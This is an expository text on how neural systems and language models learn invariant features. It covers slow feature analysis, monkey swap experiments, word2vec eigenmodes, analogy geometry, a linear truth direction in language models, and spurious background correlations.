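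Unlike the result of Oja's rule, the result of slow feature analysis does not depend on the scale of the sensors. Tripling an input or copying it ten times does not change which functions of the inputs are available, or how slowly each one varies when scaled to unit variance. In the earlier example of three inputs with a common signal, slow feature analysis would reach the best possible signal-to-noise ratio in all four versions, provided that the private noises all vary at the same speed and the signal varies more slowly. However, the method depends on timing. If a cow and its meadow come into view and leave together, they have the same time course, so no measure of slowness can separate them.

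Wiskott and Sejnowski stacked several such modules into a simple model of the visual system and trained it on one-dimensional objects. The same network learned to ignore position, size, rotation, contrast or, less well, illumination, depending only on the training sequences. It generalised to new objects after training on a few, but did worse when it had to learn several of these invariances at once.

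*Slow Feature Analysis: A Theoretical Analysis of Optimal Free Responses* (Wiskott, 2003) derives the ideal outputs for training in which patterns cross the retina one at a time, with blank intervals between them. Each output must return to the same value in every blank, and the slowest way to leave that value and come back is half a sine wave. In the ideal solution, an output may respond to every pattern, but with a different size and sign for each. As a pattern crosses the retina, the outputs' joint activity grows and shrinks along a direction specific to that pattern, at right angles to the directions for other patterns. The response therefore changes with position, but the code is parallel in the sense used for decoders, because one linear readout can tell two patterns apart at every position.

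The same analysis predicts that if one pattern stays in view much longer than the others, the first few outputs may all describe that pattern. Wiskott found no clear sign of this in simulations, but the presentation times ranged only from 70 to 85 steps. He often found an output that responded almost identically to every pattern and so carried information only about the pattern's location or size. Franzius, Wilbert and Wiskott (2008) used such outputs in *Invariant Object Recognition with Slow Feature Analysis*. Their model extracted the identity, position and rotation angle of three-dimensional objects, each independently of the others. The objects appeared against uniform backgrounds, so the model did not have to separate them from their surroundings.

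### A local rule from the slowness objective

Slow feature analysis requires the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix of rates of change, which is an odd thing for a neuron to compute. A little algebra turns the problem into one that Hebbian learning can solve. For two successive outputs,

(yₜ − yₜ₋₁)² + (yₜ + yₜ₋₁)² = 2yₜ² + 2yₜ₋₁².

At unit variance, the right-hand side averages 4, so making the differences small is the same as making the sums large. Oja's rule maximises variance, so applying it to sums of successive inputs and outputs will find the slowest feature if the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

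Windolf, Lipshutz and colleagues (2020), in *A biologically plausible neural network for Slow Feature Analysis*, derived a complete network from this identity. Each weight changes by

Δwᵢ = 2η (ȳ x̄ᵢ − a xᵢ),

where ȳ and x̄ᵢ are now sums over the present and previous steps, and a is the weighted sum of the present inputs. The rule needs only quantities available at the synapse. Its first part is very close to Földiák's ȳxᵢ. The second part differs in purpose, since a xᵢ compensates for correlations among the inputs, whereas Földiák's ȳwᵢ only keeps the weights from growing without limit. The network also has connections among its outputs that keep them distinct. After training on small patches that moved across 13 natural images, it developed features resembling complex cells. One biological difficulty is that the synapse needs a slow variable on both sides, and the sending side is a less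 likely place for one. For inputs that look the same forwards and backwards in time, Windolf and colleagues give a version that needs it only on the receiving side.

*Normative framework for deriving neural networks with multi-compartmental neurons and non-Hebbian plasticity* (Lipshutz, Bahroun and colleagues, 2023) extended the derivation to a family of learning tasks, including finding what two streams of input have in common. The resulting rules are still local, but they depend on currents in separate parts of the neuron as well as its output, so they are no longer strictly Hebbian.

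Sprekeler and colleagues had already explained how the trace rule fits in. In continuous time, slow feature analysis amounts to Hebbian learning on smoothed signals. The trace rule smooths them too, with a different filter. For uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, it strengthens a sine wave of frequency ω at a rate proportional to

1 / (1 + ω²/γ²),

where 1/γ is the length of the memory. For slow signals this is close to 1 − ω²/γ², which ranks signals exactly as slow feature analysis does. With a memory of 0.2 units of time, the rates for view, identity and lighting are 0.50, 0.96 and 0.998. The trace rule therefore suppresses the view quickly, but it barely distinguishes identity from lighting, and for a long time its output will be a mixture of the two. A neuron with a short memory is less likely than the ideal method to discard the object in favour of the lighting, and less able to pull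 them apart.

### Swapping objects during eye movements

If brains learn this way, an experimenter should be able to teach them a false association by changing the order in which things appear. Li and DiCarlo (2008), in *Unsupervised Natural Experience Rapidly Alters Invariant Object Representation in Visual Cortex*, tried this on macaques. They recorded from the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual pathway whose neurons respond more strongly to some objects than to others, and largely continue to do so when the objects change position or size.

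A monkey looked freely at a blank screen. When an object appeared above or below the centre of its gaze, the monkey made a saccade, a rapid eye movement, to look directly at it. At one position, the experimenters consistently swapped the object for another during the saccade. An object P that a neuron preferred, seen at the edge of vision, became a non-preferred object N at the centre, and N became P. At the other position, the object stayed the same.

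The trace rule predicts that the neuron will begin to respond to P at the swap position as if P were an early view of N. As predicted, the neurons' preference for P over N shrank at the swap position, and could even reverse, because responses to P fell and responses to N rose. The preference survived at the other position. Preferences between control objects, which the experimenters never swapped, survived even at the swap position, so fatigue or a general loss of selectivity there is an unlikely explanation. The effect grew with the number of swaps and was detectable in single neurons after about an hour.

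A network can link views because they occur close together in time, or because successive images overlap and activate many of the same inputs. These results favor time. The two images in the swap experiment showed different objects at different places on the retina, so overlap cannot easily explain why the neurons associated them. The results also suggest that tolerance to position is less general than it looks, and that it consists at least partly of associations between particular objects and particular places. If the cortex applied a single correction for position to all objects, a change in one pair would have affected the controls too.

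The experiment broke an existing tolerance but does not show that the monkeys had originally acquired it in the same way. *Temporal Contiguity Training Influences Behavioral and Neural Measures of Viewpoint Tolerance* notes that most studies in this area, with people as well as monkeys, present sequences that do not come from a single object and so conflict with natural experience. In one study of human position tolerance, for instance, the object changed identity during half of the eye movements without the participants knowing. Li and DiCarlo (2010), in *Unsupervised Natural Visual Experience Rapidly Reshapes Size-Invariant Object Representation*, extended their work on monkeys from position to size. Jia, Hong and DiCarlo (2021), in *Unsupervised changes in core object recognition behavior are predicted by neural plasticity*, combined a model of how single neurons change with a model of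 how the population supports recognition to predict what people learn from unsupervised visual experience.

### Hebbian learning with a predictive term

Object recognition takes many layers of processing, and stacking purely Hebbian layers has worked poorly. Halvagal and Zenke (2023), in *The combination of Hebbian and predictive plasticity learns invariant object representations*, attribute this to the lack of a term that favours stable activity. For a neuron whose output y is a weighted sum, their rule is

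dwᵢ/dt = η xᵢ [ −dy/dt + (λ/σ²)(y − m) ],

where m is the long-run average of the output, σ² is its recent variance and λ sets the balance between the two terms.

The first term, the predictive one, is zero when the present output correctly predicts the next. When the edge moved from detector 1 to detector 2 in the earlier example, the output fell from 1 to 0. The predictive term is positive when the output falls, so it strengthens the currently active input, detector 2, much as the trace did. On its own, this term would also be zero for an output that never changes. In simulations without the second term, activity collapsed to zero.

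The second term is Hebbian and pushes the output away from its average. Dividing by σ² makes this push strong when the output hardly varies and weak when it varies a lot, which prevents both collapse and runaway growth.

Halvagal and Zenke first tested the rule on a single neuron with two inputs. The data formed two clusters separated along one axis, and noise spread the points along the other. Successive points usually came from the same cluster. When the noise was large enough to dominate the variance, a neuron trained with Oja's rule, or with the new rule without its predictive term, responded to the noise instead of the cluster. A neuron trained with the full rule still identified the cluster.

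They then trained a deep image network in which each layer learned separately, without error signals from the layers above. An additional term kept the neurons within a layer from becoming correlated. Afterwards, they trained a linear classifier on STL-10, a standard set of labelled photographs, to read object categories from the network's output.

| Network or input | Accuracy on STL-10 |
|---|---|
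| Full rule, each layer learning separately | 63.2% |
| Same, without the predictive term | 27.0% |
| Raw pixels, no network | 31.6% |
| Full objective, error signals passed through all layers | 72.5% |

Without the predictive term, accuracy was lower than with no network. The network's activity still filled about 50 dimensions, compared with about 15 under the full rule, so it had not collapsed. Accuracy rose over the first few layers and then fell, which suggests that the deeper layers kept plenty of variation but not the kind that distinguishes objects. When the images were shuffled, the full rule behaved much like the purely Hebbian one, so its advantage depends on the order of the images.

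The same rule also reproduced the pattern of the swap experiment. Halvagal and Zenke trained a network until its responses no longer depended on where an object appeared, then swapped one object for another as it moved from one peripheral position to the centre. The output units lost their object preference at that position but kept it at the other, and their responses to control objects did not change. The match is qualitative, but it includes both the fall in responses to P and the rise in responses to N.

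Most of this training was simpler than visual experience. The "successive" images for the classification tests were two randomly altered versions of the same photograph. The network learns to ignore what the alterations change, but they never move an animal from one place to another. A cow's meadow usually appears in both versions, so it is as predictable as the cow. To learn to ignore the meadow, the network would need sequences in which the cow leaves it. Halvagal and Zenke also used computer-generated videos in which the viewing angle, size or colour changed gradually, and there too the network separated object identity only with the predictive term.

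## How language models form features from co-occurring words and statements

Language models learn from text, so the words around a given word are both its context and the model's only evidence of its meaning. The model is trained to predict words from their neighbours, using gradient descent on the prediction error. Unlike the Hebbian rules, this method has a target, but the target comes from the same text as the input.

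### What gradient descent shares with Hebb's rule

For one linear unit with output y and target t, gradient descent on the squared error changes each weight by

Δwᵢ = η xᵢ (t − y).

Hebb's rule is the delta rule with the receiving unit's output, y, in place of its error, t − y. Both rules multiply the sending unit's activity by a quantity from the receiving unit, so a connection doesn't change when its sending unit is inactive. Under gradient descent, that quantity is an error that depends on the target and, in a deep network, on all the later layers.

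Multiplying out gives ηxᵢt − ηxᵢy. The first term is Hebbian learning with the target in place of the output. The second is Hebbian learning in reverse, which keeps the weights from growing without limit. Unlike Oja's rule, which extracts what the inputs share with each other, gradient descent extracts what they share with the target. In the earlier example of three inputs with a common signal s, gradient descent, like Oja's rule, gives the inputs equal weights (0.25 each) if the target is s. But if the target is the private noise of the first input, the weights become (0.75, −0.25, −0.25), and most of the shared signal cancels.

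In some conditions, gradient updates also resemble Hebbian updates. Weight decay, a common addition to gradient descent, shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. Koplow, Poggio and Ziyin (2025), in *Ubiquity of Emergent Hebbian Dynamics in Regularized Learning*, write the full update as g − γW, where g is the learning signal, γ the rate of decay and W the matrix of weights. When training has nearly settled, the two parts cancel on average, so the average learning signal is γW, which strengthens the existing weights, as a Hebbian update does. The dot product of the average learning signal and the average Hebbian update is positive, because it equals γ times the layer's mean squared output.

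The argument requires weight decay and training that has continued until the weights have almost stopped changing. A stronger version, in which the two updates tend to agree on individual inputs as well as on average, also requires input vectors of nearly constant length. Noise has the opposite effect to decay because it enlarges the weights. The learning signal must then shrink them, so it resembles Hebb's rule with the sign reversed. In a regression task, the decay rate at the boundary between the two regimes was proportional to the variance of the noise.

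The table below gives the cosine between the learning signal and the Hebbian update at the end of training, for four decay rates. A transformer is the type of network used in current language models.

| Network and learning signal | 0 | 0.00005 | 0.0005 | 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small regression network, gradient descent | −0.10 | −0.06 | 0.17 | 0.59 |
| Small transformer, gradient descent | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.47 | 0.88 |
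| Small regression network, random signal | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

In the last row, the learning signal came from an untrained network with random weights, so there was nothing to learn from it, yet the cosine still reached 0.50. A Hebbian-looking update is therefore evidence of a balance with weight decay, but not much evidence of which features a network acquires. When Koplow and colleagues trained an image classifier with Oja's rule itself, it performed poorly, and its updates did not align with those of gradient descent. All their networks were small, and some layers in the larger ones had anti-Hebbian updates even under strong decay, which they could not explain.

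### Word vectors as eigenmodes of co-occurrence

There is a closer connection in the simplest language models. Word2vec, which Tomas Mikolov and colleagues published in 2013, gives each word a vector, or embedding, and adjusts the vectors so that words which often occur near each other have a large dot product. Let Pᵢ be the frequency of word i, and Pᵢⱼ the frequency with which i and j occur together in a short stretch of text. By chance alone they would occur together with frequency PᵢPⱼ. The normalised co-occurrence matrix compares the two:

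M\*ᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ).

The entry is 0 if a pair occurs together as often as expected by chance, 1 if it does so three times as often, and −2 if it never does. For pairs near chance, the entry is close to the pointwise mutual information, which is the logarithm of Pᵢⱼ/(PᵢPⱼ).

Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, replaced the word2vec error with an approximation that holds for small vectors. Training on it gives very similar results, and the mathematics becomes solvable. The task reduces to choosing vectors whose dot products match the entries of M\* as closely as possible. If each word has only one coordinate, so that w lists one number per word, gradient descent changes w in proportion to

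M\*w − (w·w)w.

This is the averaged form of Oja's rule with M\* in place of the covariance matrix and w·w in place of w·Cw. The vector w stops changing when it is an eigenvector of M\* whose squared length equals its eigenvalue, and only the top eigenvector is stable. So although word2vec learns from errors, it behaves like a Hebbian process on the table of co-occurrences.

Vectors with more coordinates use more eigenvectors, also called eigenmodes. Each of a word's coordinates is its entry in one eigenvector times the square root of that eigenvector's eigenvalue. Karkada and colleagues found that training adds these modes one at a time until every coordinate is used. In vectors trained on Wikipedia, each of the top modes corresponds to a recognisable topic.

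Current language models predict the next word from all the text before it, so the relevant table has a row for each word and a column for each preceding text, and records whether the word ever follows that text. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, found that training tends to factor this table after subtracting each column's average. The model again learns stronger components first. In a small data set of sentences such as "The organism that grows roots is …", the strongest component separated plants from animals, and the next separated mammals from other animals. The analysis assumes that training can set the vector for each preceding text freely, whereas a real network must compute it from the words. It also assumes at least as many dimensions as words, and weight decay close to zero.

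### Man, woman, king and queen

Word2vec gives a word the same vector in every sentence, so the vector is context-free by construction. It is less obvious whether an attribute that many words share, such as gender, has the same direction in all of them. The familiar evidence that it does is that the vector for "king", minus the vector for "man", plus the vector for "woman", is close to the vector for "queen".

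*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) explains these analogies with a model in which each word is a list of attributes, each with the value +1 or −1. Every attribute has a strength s between 0 and 1 and affects co-occurrence independently of the others. If both values of an attribute are equally common, agreeing on it multiplies two words' ratio M = Pᵢⱼ/(PᵢPⱼ) by 1 + s, and differing on it multiplies M by 1 − s.

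Suppose royalty has strength 0.5 and gender 0.3. Man and woman agree on royalty and differ on gender, so their ratio is 1.5 × 0.7 = 1.05. The ratio is 0.5 × 1.3 = 0.65 for man and king, 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 for man and queen, and 1.5 × 1.3 = 1.95 for man with itself. The matrix of these ratios has four eigenvectors, and scaling each by the square root of its eigenvalue gives the coordinates of the words.

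| | Common to all | Royalty | Gender | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 1 | −0.71 | −0.55 | 0.39 |
| Woman | 1 | −0.71 | 0.55 | −0.39 |
| King | 1 | 0.71 | −0.55 | −0.39 |
| Queen | 1 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| Eigenvalue | 4 | 2 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

An embedding with three dimensions keeps the first three columns. The steps from man to woman and from king to queen are then identical because both change only the gender coordinate. Gender therefore has a parallel code for commoners and royals, and king − man + woman is exactly queen.

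A fourth dimension represents the interaction between gender and royalty, which is positive for man and queen and negative for woman and king. The step from man to woman becomes (0, 0, 1.10, −0.77) and the step from king to queen becomes (0, 0, 1.10, 0.77). The cosine between these steps falls from 1 to 0.33, an angle of about 70 degrees. King − man + woman now lies closer to king than to queen. A gender decoder trained on man and woman still classifies king and queen correctly, but they lie a third as far from its threshold, so noise would cause more errors. In general, the cosine is (1 − s)/(1 + s), where s is the strength of royalty. The more an attribute affects which words occur near a given word, the more it rotates the directions of the other attributes.

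In this example, a small embedding produces a context-free direction because it has too few dimensions to represent anything else. This holds only if every attribute is stronger than every interaction. With a third attribute of strength 0.1, the eight possible words give eigenvalues of 0.8 for that attribute and 1.2 for the interaction of gender and royalty, so any embedding large enough to include all three attributes also includes the interaction.

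It also depends on which matrix the dot products have to match. Taking the logarithm of M turns the product of the attributes' effects into a sum, which has no term for a combination of attributes. The table compares the results for the same four words when the embedding has enough dimensions for every mode.

| Matrix | Royalty | Gender | Interaction | Cosine between gender steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
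| Ratio M | 2 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.33 |
| Word2vec's M\* | 2.08 | 1.13 | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| log M | 2.20 | 1.24 | 0 | 1 |

Larger embeddings therefore pick up a lot of context when built from the plain ratio, a little from word2vec's matrix and none from the logarithm. Korchinski and colleagues tested the ratio and the logarithm on Wikipedia text, using a vocabulary of 10,000 words and 19,544 analogies of 13 kinds. As the model predicts, the logarithm was always more accurate, and its accuracy levelled off at large embedding sizes instead of depending on the exact number of dimensions.

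Real co-occurrences do not factor so neatly. With random noise added to the model, analogies still worked in embeddings with a moderate number of dimensions but failed in larger ones, because the extra dimensions held modes that reflected only noise. Analogies were little affected by deleting every direct co-occurrence of the paired words, such as king with queen. The gender direction comes from how the words co-occur with the entire vocabulary, and the deleted entries are a tiny part of the matrix. The model does not cover ambiguous words such as "bank", which would need one list of attributes for rivers and another for money.

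### Months, years and places

Many attributes vary continuously instead of taking two values. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) reports that how often two months occur together in Wikipedia, relative to chance, depends mainly on how far apart they are in the calendar. When the entries of a matrix depend only on this distance, its eigenvectors are waves around the year. The slowest waves complete one cycle a year and come as a pair, a cosine and a sine. Using the two as coordinates places the twelve months on a circle, 30 degrees apart.

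Waves with more cycles add smaller ripples. If the matrix entries decay exponentially with the interval between months, the wave with n cycles a year has an amplitude proportional to

1 / √(1 + (πσn)²),

where σ is the interval, in half-years, over which the entries fall by a factor of e. For an interval of three months, the second wave is 56% as large as the first and the third 39%.

On such a circle, the direction of "one month later" depends on the month. In the plane of the slowest wave, the step from January to February points exactly opposite to the step from July to August, so a decoder that learned to tell earlier from later in winter would be wrong in summer. But the same 30-degree turn takes any month to the next in that plane. The faster waves need turns of 60 degrees, 90 degrees and so on, and one linear transformation can perform all these turns. A fixed transformation likewise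 relates the hippocampal maps of self and prey, although their codes do not share a direction.

Years do not wrap around, so they lie on an open curve. A linear readout can recover the date from this curve, and does so more precisely with more components. US states form a curved sheet on which the leading components vary slowly across the country.

Tests of these predictions used word vectors from 2.72 billion words of Wikipedia and the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model with two billion parameters, on short prompts ending in a month, a year or a state. In both the word vectors and the activations, the months formed a loop and the years an open curve, much like the predicted ones. A Google model that produces vectors for whole texts gave similar results for states. The theory usually gets the overall size of the shapes wrong because it assumes that M\* has no negative eigenvalues,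 whereas about half are negative on Wikipedia.

Departures from the predicted shapes help show where context enters. The curve of years in the word vectors has kinks at the two world wars because Wikipedia articles mention those years in connection with the fighting. "May" is out of place among the months because its vector also reflects its use as a verb. In Gemma, "May" is not out of place when the prompt makes its meaning clear, and the arrangement of the months becomes more circular from layer to layer as the network uses the surrounding words. Gemma's activations also reflect spelling. Years with the same final digits have similar activations because the model receives each digit separately, and the strongest component for the states marked names made of two tokens (the units into which a model divides text) rather than a place.

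As with analogies, the circle remains when the researchers delete all co-occurrences of one month with another. Many other words are seasonal, such as "ski", which occurs more often with December than with August, so the time of year affects a large part of the matrix. The researchers could recover the circle from ten strongly seasonal words, but not from number words, which have no season.

### Categories within categories

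Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, applied the same reasoning to hierarchies of categories, such as bird, animal and organism. They used WordNet, a database that links each noun to more general ones, and found that M\* for two words falls roughly exponentially with the number of links between them.

For a small tree of organisms they fitted the entries as 1.967e^(−1.235d), where d is the number of links. The tree has organism at the top, plant and animal below it, and flower, tree, bird and fish at the bottom. Its leading eigenvalues work out as follows:

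- 3.47 for a mode with the same sign on all seven words;
- 2.71 for a mode that separates plant, flower and tree from animal, bird and fish;
- 1.80 each for a mode that separates flower from tree and one that separates bird from fish.

Nava and Wyart prove that, for a balanced tree of any depth with two branches at each fork, broad distinctions have larger eigenvalues than finer ones if co-occurrence is positive and decreases with distance. A small embedding therefore has a direction for animals in general before it has one for any particular kind. The plant–animal direction gives bird and fish the same value. The bird–fish direction is zero for every plant, so it applies only within the animal branch and leaves the broader category unchanged.

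The test used balanced four-level trees sampled from WordNet, up to 5,000 for each root word. The predicted directions were compared with those among word2vec vectors and among the output vectors of Gemma 2B, which the model uses to score each possible next word. Both sets of vectors matched the predictions far better than they did when the words were randomly shuffled.

Park and colleagues had found that, in such vectors, the step from a category to a subcategory is nearly at right angles to the category itself. They explained this by its function, arguing that a model should be able to change bird into fish without making the thing less of an animal. Nava and Wyart obtained nearly the same angles from the fitted formula alone, which includes no assumptions about function. The pattern is therefore weak evidence that training shaped these vectors for that purpose, although the network may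 still use it. The test also left out ambiguous words and used vectors that are the same in every sentence, so it provides little evidence about whether "animal" keeps its direction in the activations that a sentence produces.

### A direction for true statements

Whole statements can share features as well. Several groups have found that a probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's activations, can separate true statements from false ones with a single direction, even across subjects as different as arithmetic and capital cities. It isn't obvious why a network that only predicts words should have such a direction. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues propose the truth co-occurrence hypothesis in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025), which is that true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. If it holds, evidence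 that one statement is false helps to predict the next.

False events tended to occur together in a set of 2,913 news articles whose events annotators had labelled for factuality. About 2.1% of the events were labelled certainly false. If these were scattered at random, two events from the same article would both be false with a probability of 0.00044, but the observed figure was 0.0009. When one event in an article is false, the chance that another is also false is therefore about 4.3%, rather than 2.1%. The effect is modest, and it does not show that writers who make one mistake tend to make others, because the label marks events that an article presents as not having happened, such as a cancelled meeting.

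The researchers built an artificial data set to test whether such clustering is enough to produce a truth direction. Every text in it has four tokens, x y x′ y′. The tokens x and x′ stand for subjects, such as "the capital of France", and y and y′ stand for attributes, such as "Paris". Each subject has one correct attribute, g(x). Both attributes in a text are correct with probability ρ, and otherwise both are random.

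Suppose ρ is 0.8 and there are many possible attributes. A model that ignores the first pair can do no better than give g(x′) a probability of about 0.8 every time. On correct texts this costs log₂(1/0.8), or 0.32 bits. On random texts it costs 2.32 bits more than necessary, because only 0.2 of the probability remains for all the other attributes. The average is 0.72 bits, which is the binary entropy

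H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ).

A model that infers from the first pair whether the text is true saves this whole amount. The saving is largest at ρ = 0.5, where it is 1 bit, and falls to 0.08 bits at ρ = 0.99.

### How memorised facts produce a general direction

The simplest network that Ravfogel and colleagues studied has one layer of attention, the part of a transformer that lets each token's activity draw on earlier tokens. Here it takes a plain average of what each token contributes. After training, a subject contributes its correct attribute and subtracts itself, and an attribute contributes its correct subject and subtracts itself. If "capital of France" comes before "Paris", the contributions are

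(Paris − France) + (France − Paris) = 0.

If it comes before "Rome", they are

(Paris − France) + (Italy − Rome),

and nothing cancels. With learned coefficients the cancellation is only partial, but the activity vector is still shorter after a true pair than after a false one.

Layer normalisation, a standard step in transformers, then divides the vector by its length. With all the coefficients set to 1 and the terms for position left out, the vector at the second subject has length 0.75 after a true pair and 1 after a false one. Before the division, the correct second attribute has a value of 0.33 in both cases. The division raises this to 0.45 after a true pair, where no other attribute has any support. After a false pair the value stays at 0.33, and "Paris", left over from the first pair, has the same value. In a network with 20 subjects, these values give the correct answer a probability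 of about 60% after a true pair and 26% after a false one.

Normalisation also creates the truth direction. The leftover terms differ from one false statement to another, so before normalisation the false statements surround the true ones on all sides, and no plane can separate the two groups. But the length of the leftover terms does not depend on the subject. Suppose every statement's vector has a component of 1 on some common axis, such as the one for position, and a false statement adds leftover terms of length 2 at right angles to it. Dividing each vector by its total length leaves the common component at 1 for true statements but reduces it to about 0.45 for false ones, so one threshold separates them whatever the subject. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, in their model, true and false statements are linearly separable at the first attribute only with normalisation.

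The network has to learn the facts before the cancellation can develop, because the cancellation uses them. In a version that learned all its weights, with 512 subjects and ρ at 0.99, the network memorised the correct attributes within about 1,000 training batches. It then predicted the correct second attribute with near certainty even in false texts. The truth direction appeared quite suddenly after about 7,500 batches, and the network's confidence on false texts fell at about the same time. The general feature came last because the network computes it from the particular ones, whereas word vectors acquire broad categories before fine distinctions. A larger share of true texts delayed the direction, but it still emerged at ρ = 0.999. When every text was true, it never emerged in this version, although it did in the simplest network.

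In this account, "true" means only that an attribute is the usual one for its subject in the training data. The mechanism does not compare statements with the world. If most texts about a subject repeated the same myth, the network would memorise the myth, and a text that contradicted it would produce a longer vector than one that repeated it.

Ravfogel and colleagues also trained small, otherwise standard transformers on English sentences about facts such as where people work, pairing true sentences with true ones and false sentences with false ones. The same two phases appeared, and by the end of training the final layer separated true from false almost perfectly. But each network learned only one kind of fact, so the experiment could not show whether a direction learned from facts about workplaces would also separate true from false for facts about languages.

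The researchers then tested Llama-3-8B, a Meta language model trained on ordinary text, on sentences about which language a person speaks. After two false sentences, the probability of the correct language in the next sentence was 4.55 times lower than after two true ones. A probe classified sentences as true or false with over 95% accuracy in the middle and late layers. The researchers also tried steering, which means adding a direction to the activations to change the output. Adding three times the difference between the average activations for true and false sentences in one layer tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, even after false sentences.

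The hypothesis predicts the effect of false sentences, but the effect would also occur if the model simply continued a pattern of wrong answers without representing truth in general. The steering result is stronger evidence because it shows that the direction affects the output, although again for only one kind of fact. Neither test measures the cancellation itself, and Ravfogel and colleagues think large models are unlikely to use exactly the same mechanism. Earlier studies they cite found that the truth direction can shift when a sentence contains a negation.

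## Why correlated surroundings get built into features

Hebbian learning and gradient descent both respond to correlations, and a correlation between an object and its surroundings affects them in the same way as a correlation between two parts of the object. Suppose two of a neuron's inputs signal a cow and a third signals grass. Each input averages zero and has variance 1. The two cow inputs always agree, and each has a correlation of c with the grass input, so the covariance matrix has the rows (1, 1, c), (1, 1, c) and (c, c, 1). Its top eigenvector is proportional to (1, 1, k), where

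k = (√(1 + 8c²) − 1) / 2c.

Oja's rule converges to this direction. The last column of the table compares the output when only the grass input is active with the output when only the two cow inputs are active.

| Correlation of cow and grass | Learned weights | Grass alone, relative to cow alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71, 0.71, 0 | 0% |
| 0.2 | 0.68, 0.68, 0.25 | 19% |
| 0.5 | 0.63, 0.63, 0.46 | 37% |
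| 0.8 | 0.59, 0.59, 0.55 | 46% |
| 1 | 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 | 50% |

At a correlation of 1, grass counts as a third part of the cow.

More photographs from the same world only make the estimate of the same matrix more accurate, so the grass keeps its weight. Adding photographs in which cows and grass occur independently reduces that weight. If the correlation is 0.8 and the learner receives an equal number of such photographs, the overall correlation falls to 0.4 and the figure in the last column falls to 32%. If they make up nine tenths of the total, the figure is 8%. For small correlations, the figure roughly equals the correlation, so the feature keeps some weight on grass until the correlation is exactly zero.

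### Rotated axes fit the data equally well

Removing the correlation is not always enough, because a learner seldom receives the cow and the grass on separate inputs. It receives pixels that depend on both. Let z₁ and z₂ be two independent sources, each with variance 1, and define

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2, u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2.

These also have variance 1 and are uncorrelated, although each is an equal mixture of the two sources. Rotating the axes by any other angle also gives uncorrelated variables with variance 1. Every direction is therefore an eigenvector of the covariance matrix with the same eigenvalue, so z₁ cannot be distinguished from a mixture using that matrix alone.

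Independent component analysis (ICA) resolves the ambiguity by using more than covariances. Suppose each source is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Then u₁ is 0 half the time and ±√2 the other half, and u₂ is 0 whenever u₁ is ±√2, so u₁ and u₂ are uncorrelated but not independent. For a direction at an angle θ to z₁, the average fourth power of the output is 1 + sin²(2θ), which is 1 along either source and 2 halfway between them. The average fourth power of a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and variance 1 is 3. Mixtures are closer to Gaussian than the sources are, so ICA selects the directions whose outputs are furthest from Gaussian. If both sources are Gaussian, the value is 3 at every angle and ICA can't distinguish the sources from their mixtures.

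Independent component analysis (ICA) requires sources that are independent, non-Gaussian and combined linearly. Cows and grass with a correlation of 0.8 are not independent, so ICA cannot return both as separate components.

Neural networks also tend to learn the necessary statistics late. *Position* (2026) summarises research in which networks first learned differences between class averages, then covariances, and only later higher-order statistics. It adds that the bias may actually be towards the most frequent patterns in the data. *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026) found the same progression from pairwise to higher-order statistics in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise.

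If the sources can combine nonlinearly, even non-Gaussianity is not enough to identify them. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved this in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* for any two or more independent sources with a probability density. There are infinitely many ways to recombine such sources into new ones that have the same joint distribution but all change when any one of the original sources changes.

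One such recombination stretches the scale of each source to make it Gaussian, rotates the result and then undoes the stretching. If two independent sources are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the 45-degree rotation above leaves the point (0.5, 0.5) where it is but moves (0.9, 0.5) to (0.82, 0.18). Changing only the first original source therefore changes both new sources, which are still independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. A learner that receives only images cannot determine which pair of sources produced them, and features that separate one pair will mix the other.

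*A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that the theorem holds even with unlimited data, but that real data may have structure that favours the right solution. To test existing methods, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of images, using six methods designed to separate factors such as shape, size and position. They ran each method with six settings and 50 random seeds. The setting and the seed seemed to matter more than the method, and they could not reliably pick out the good models without knowing the true factors.

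The theorem applies to learners that receive single images and no other information. Several kinds of additional information can fix the axes:

- **Time.** Slow feature analysis can separate the sources if they vary at different speeds.
- **Paired examples.** Two pictures of the same cow in different places differ in only one of the true sources, but in both of the rotated ones.
- **Interventions.** Someone who places cows at random removes their correlation with the background. Making one source vary more than the other also breaks the tie between eigenvalues.
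- **Many tasks.** If each task depends on one source, a readout from the true axes needs one weight and a readout from rotated axes needs two. A penalty on the number of weights then favours the true axes, unless every task needs the same mixture.

### Predictors keep whatever predicts

A network trained with labels has a target, but the target can favour the surroundings too. Suppose a network must estimate a property s of an object from two inputs. One is x, which equals s plus noise of variance 1. The other is the background b, which has a correlation of 0.8 with s. Both s and b average zero and have variance 1. The best linear estimate is

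0.26x + 0.59b,

so the background gets more than twice the weight of the object. The mean squared error is 0.26, compared with 0.50 for the best estimate that uses only x. Discarding the background would therefore nearly double the training error. In a world where s and b are unrelated, the first estimate has an error of 0.96, hardly better than always guessing the average, while the second still has an error of 0.50.

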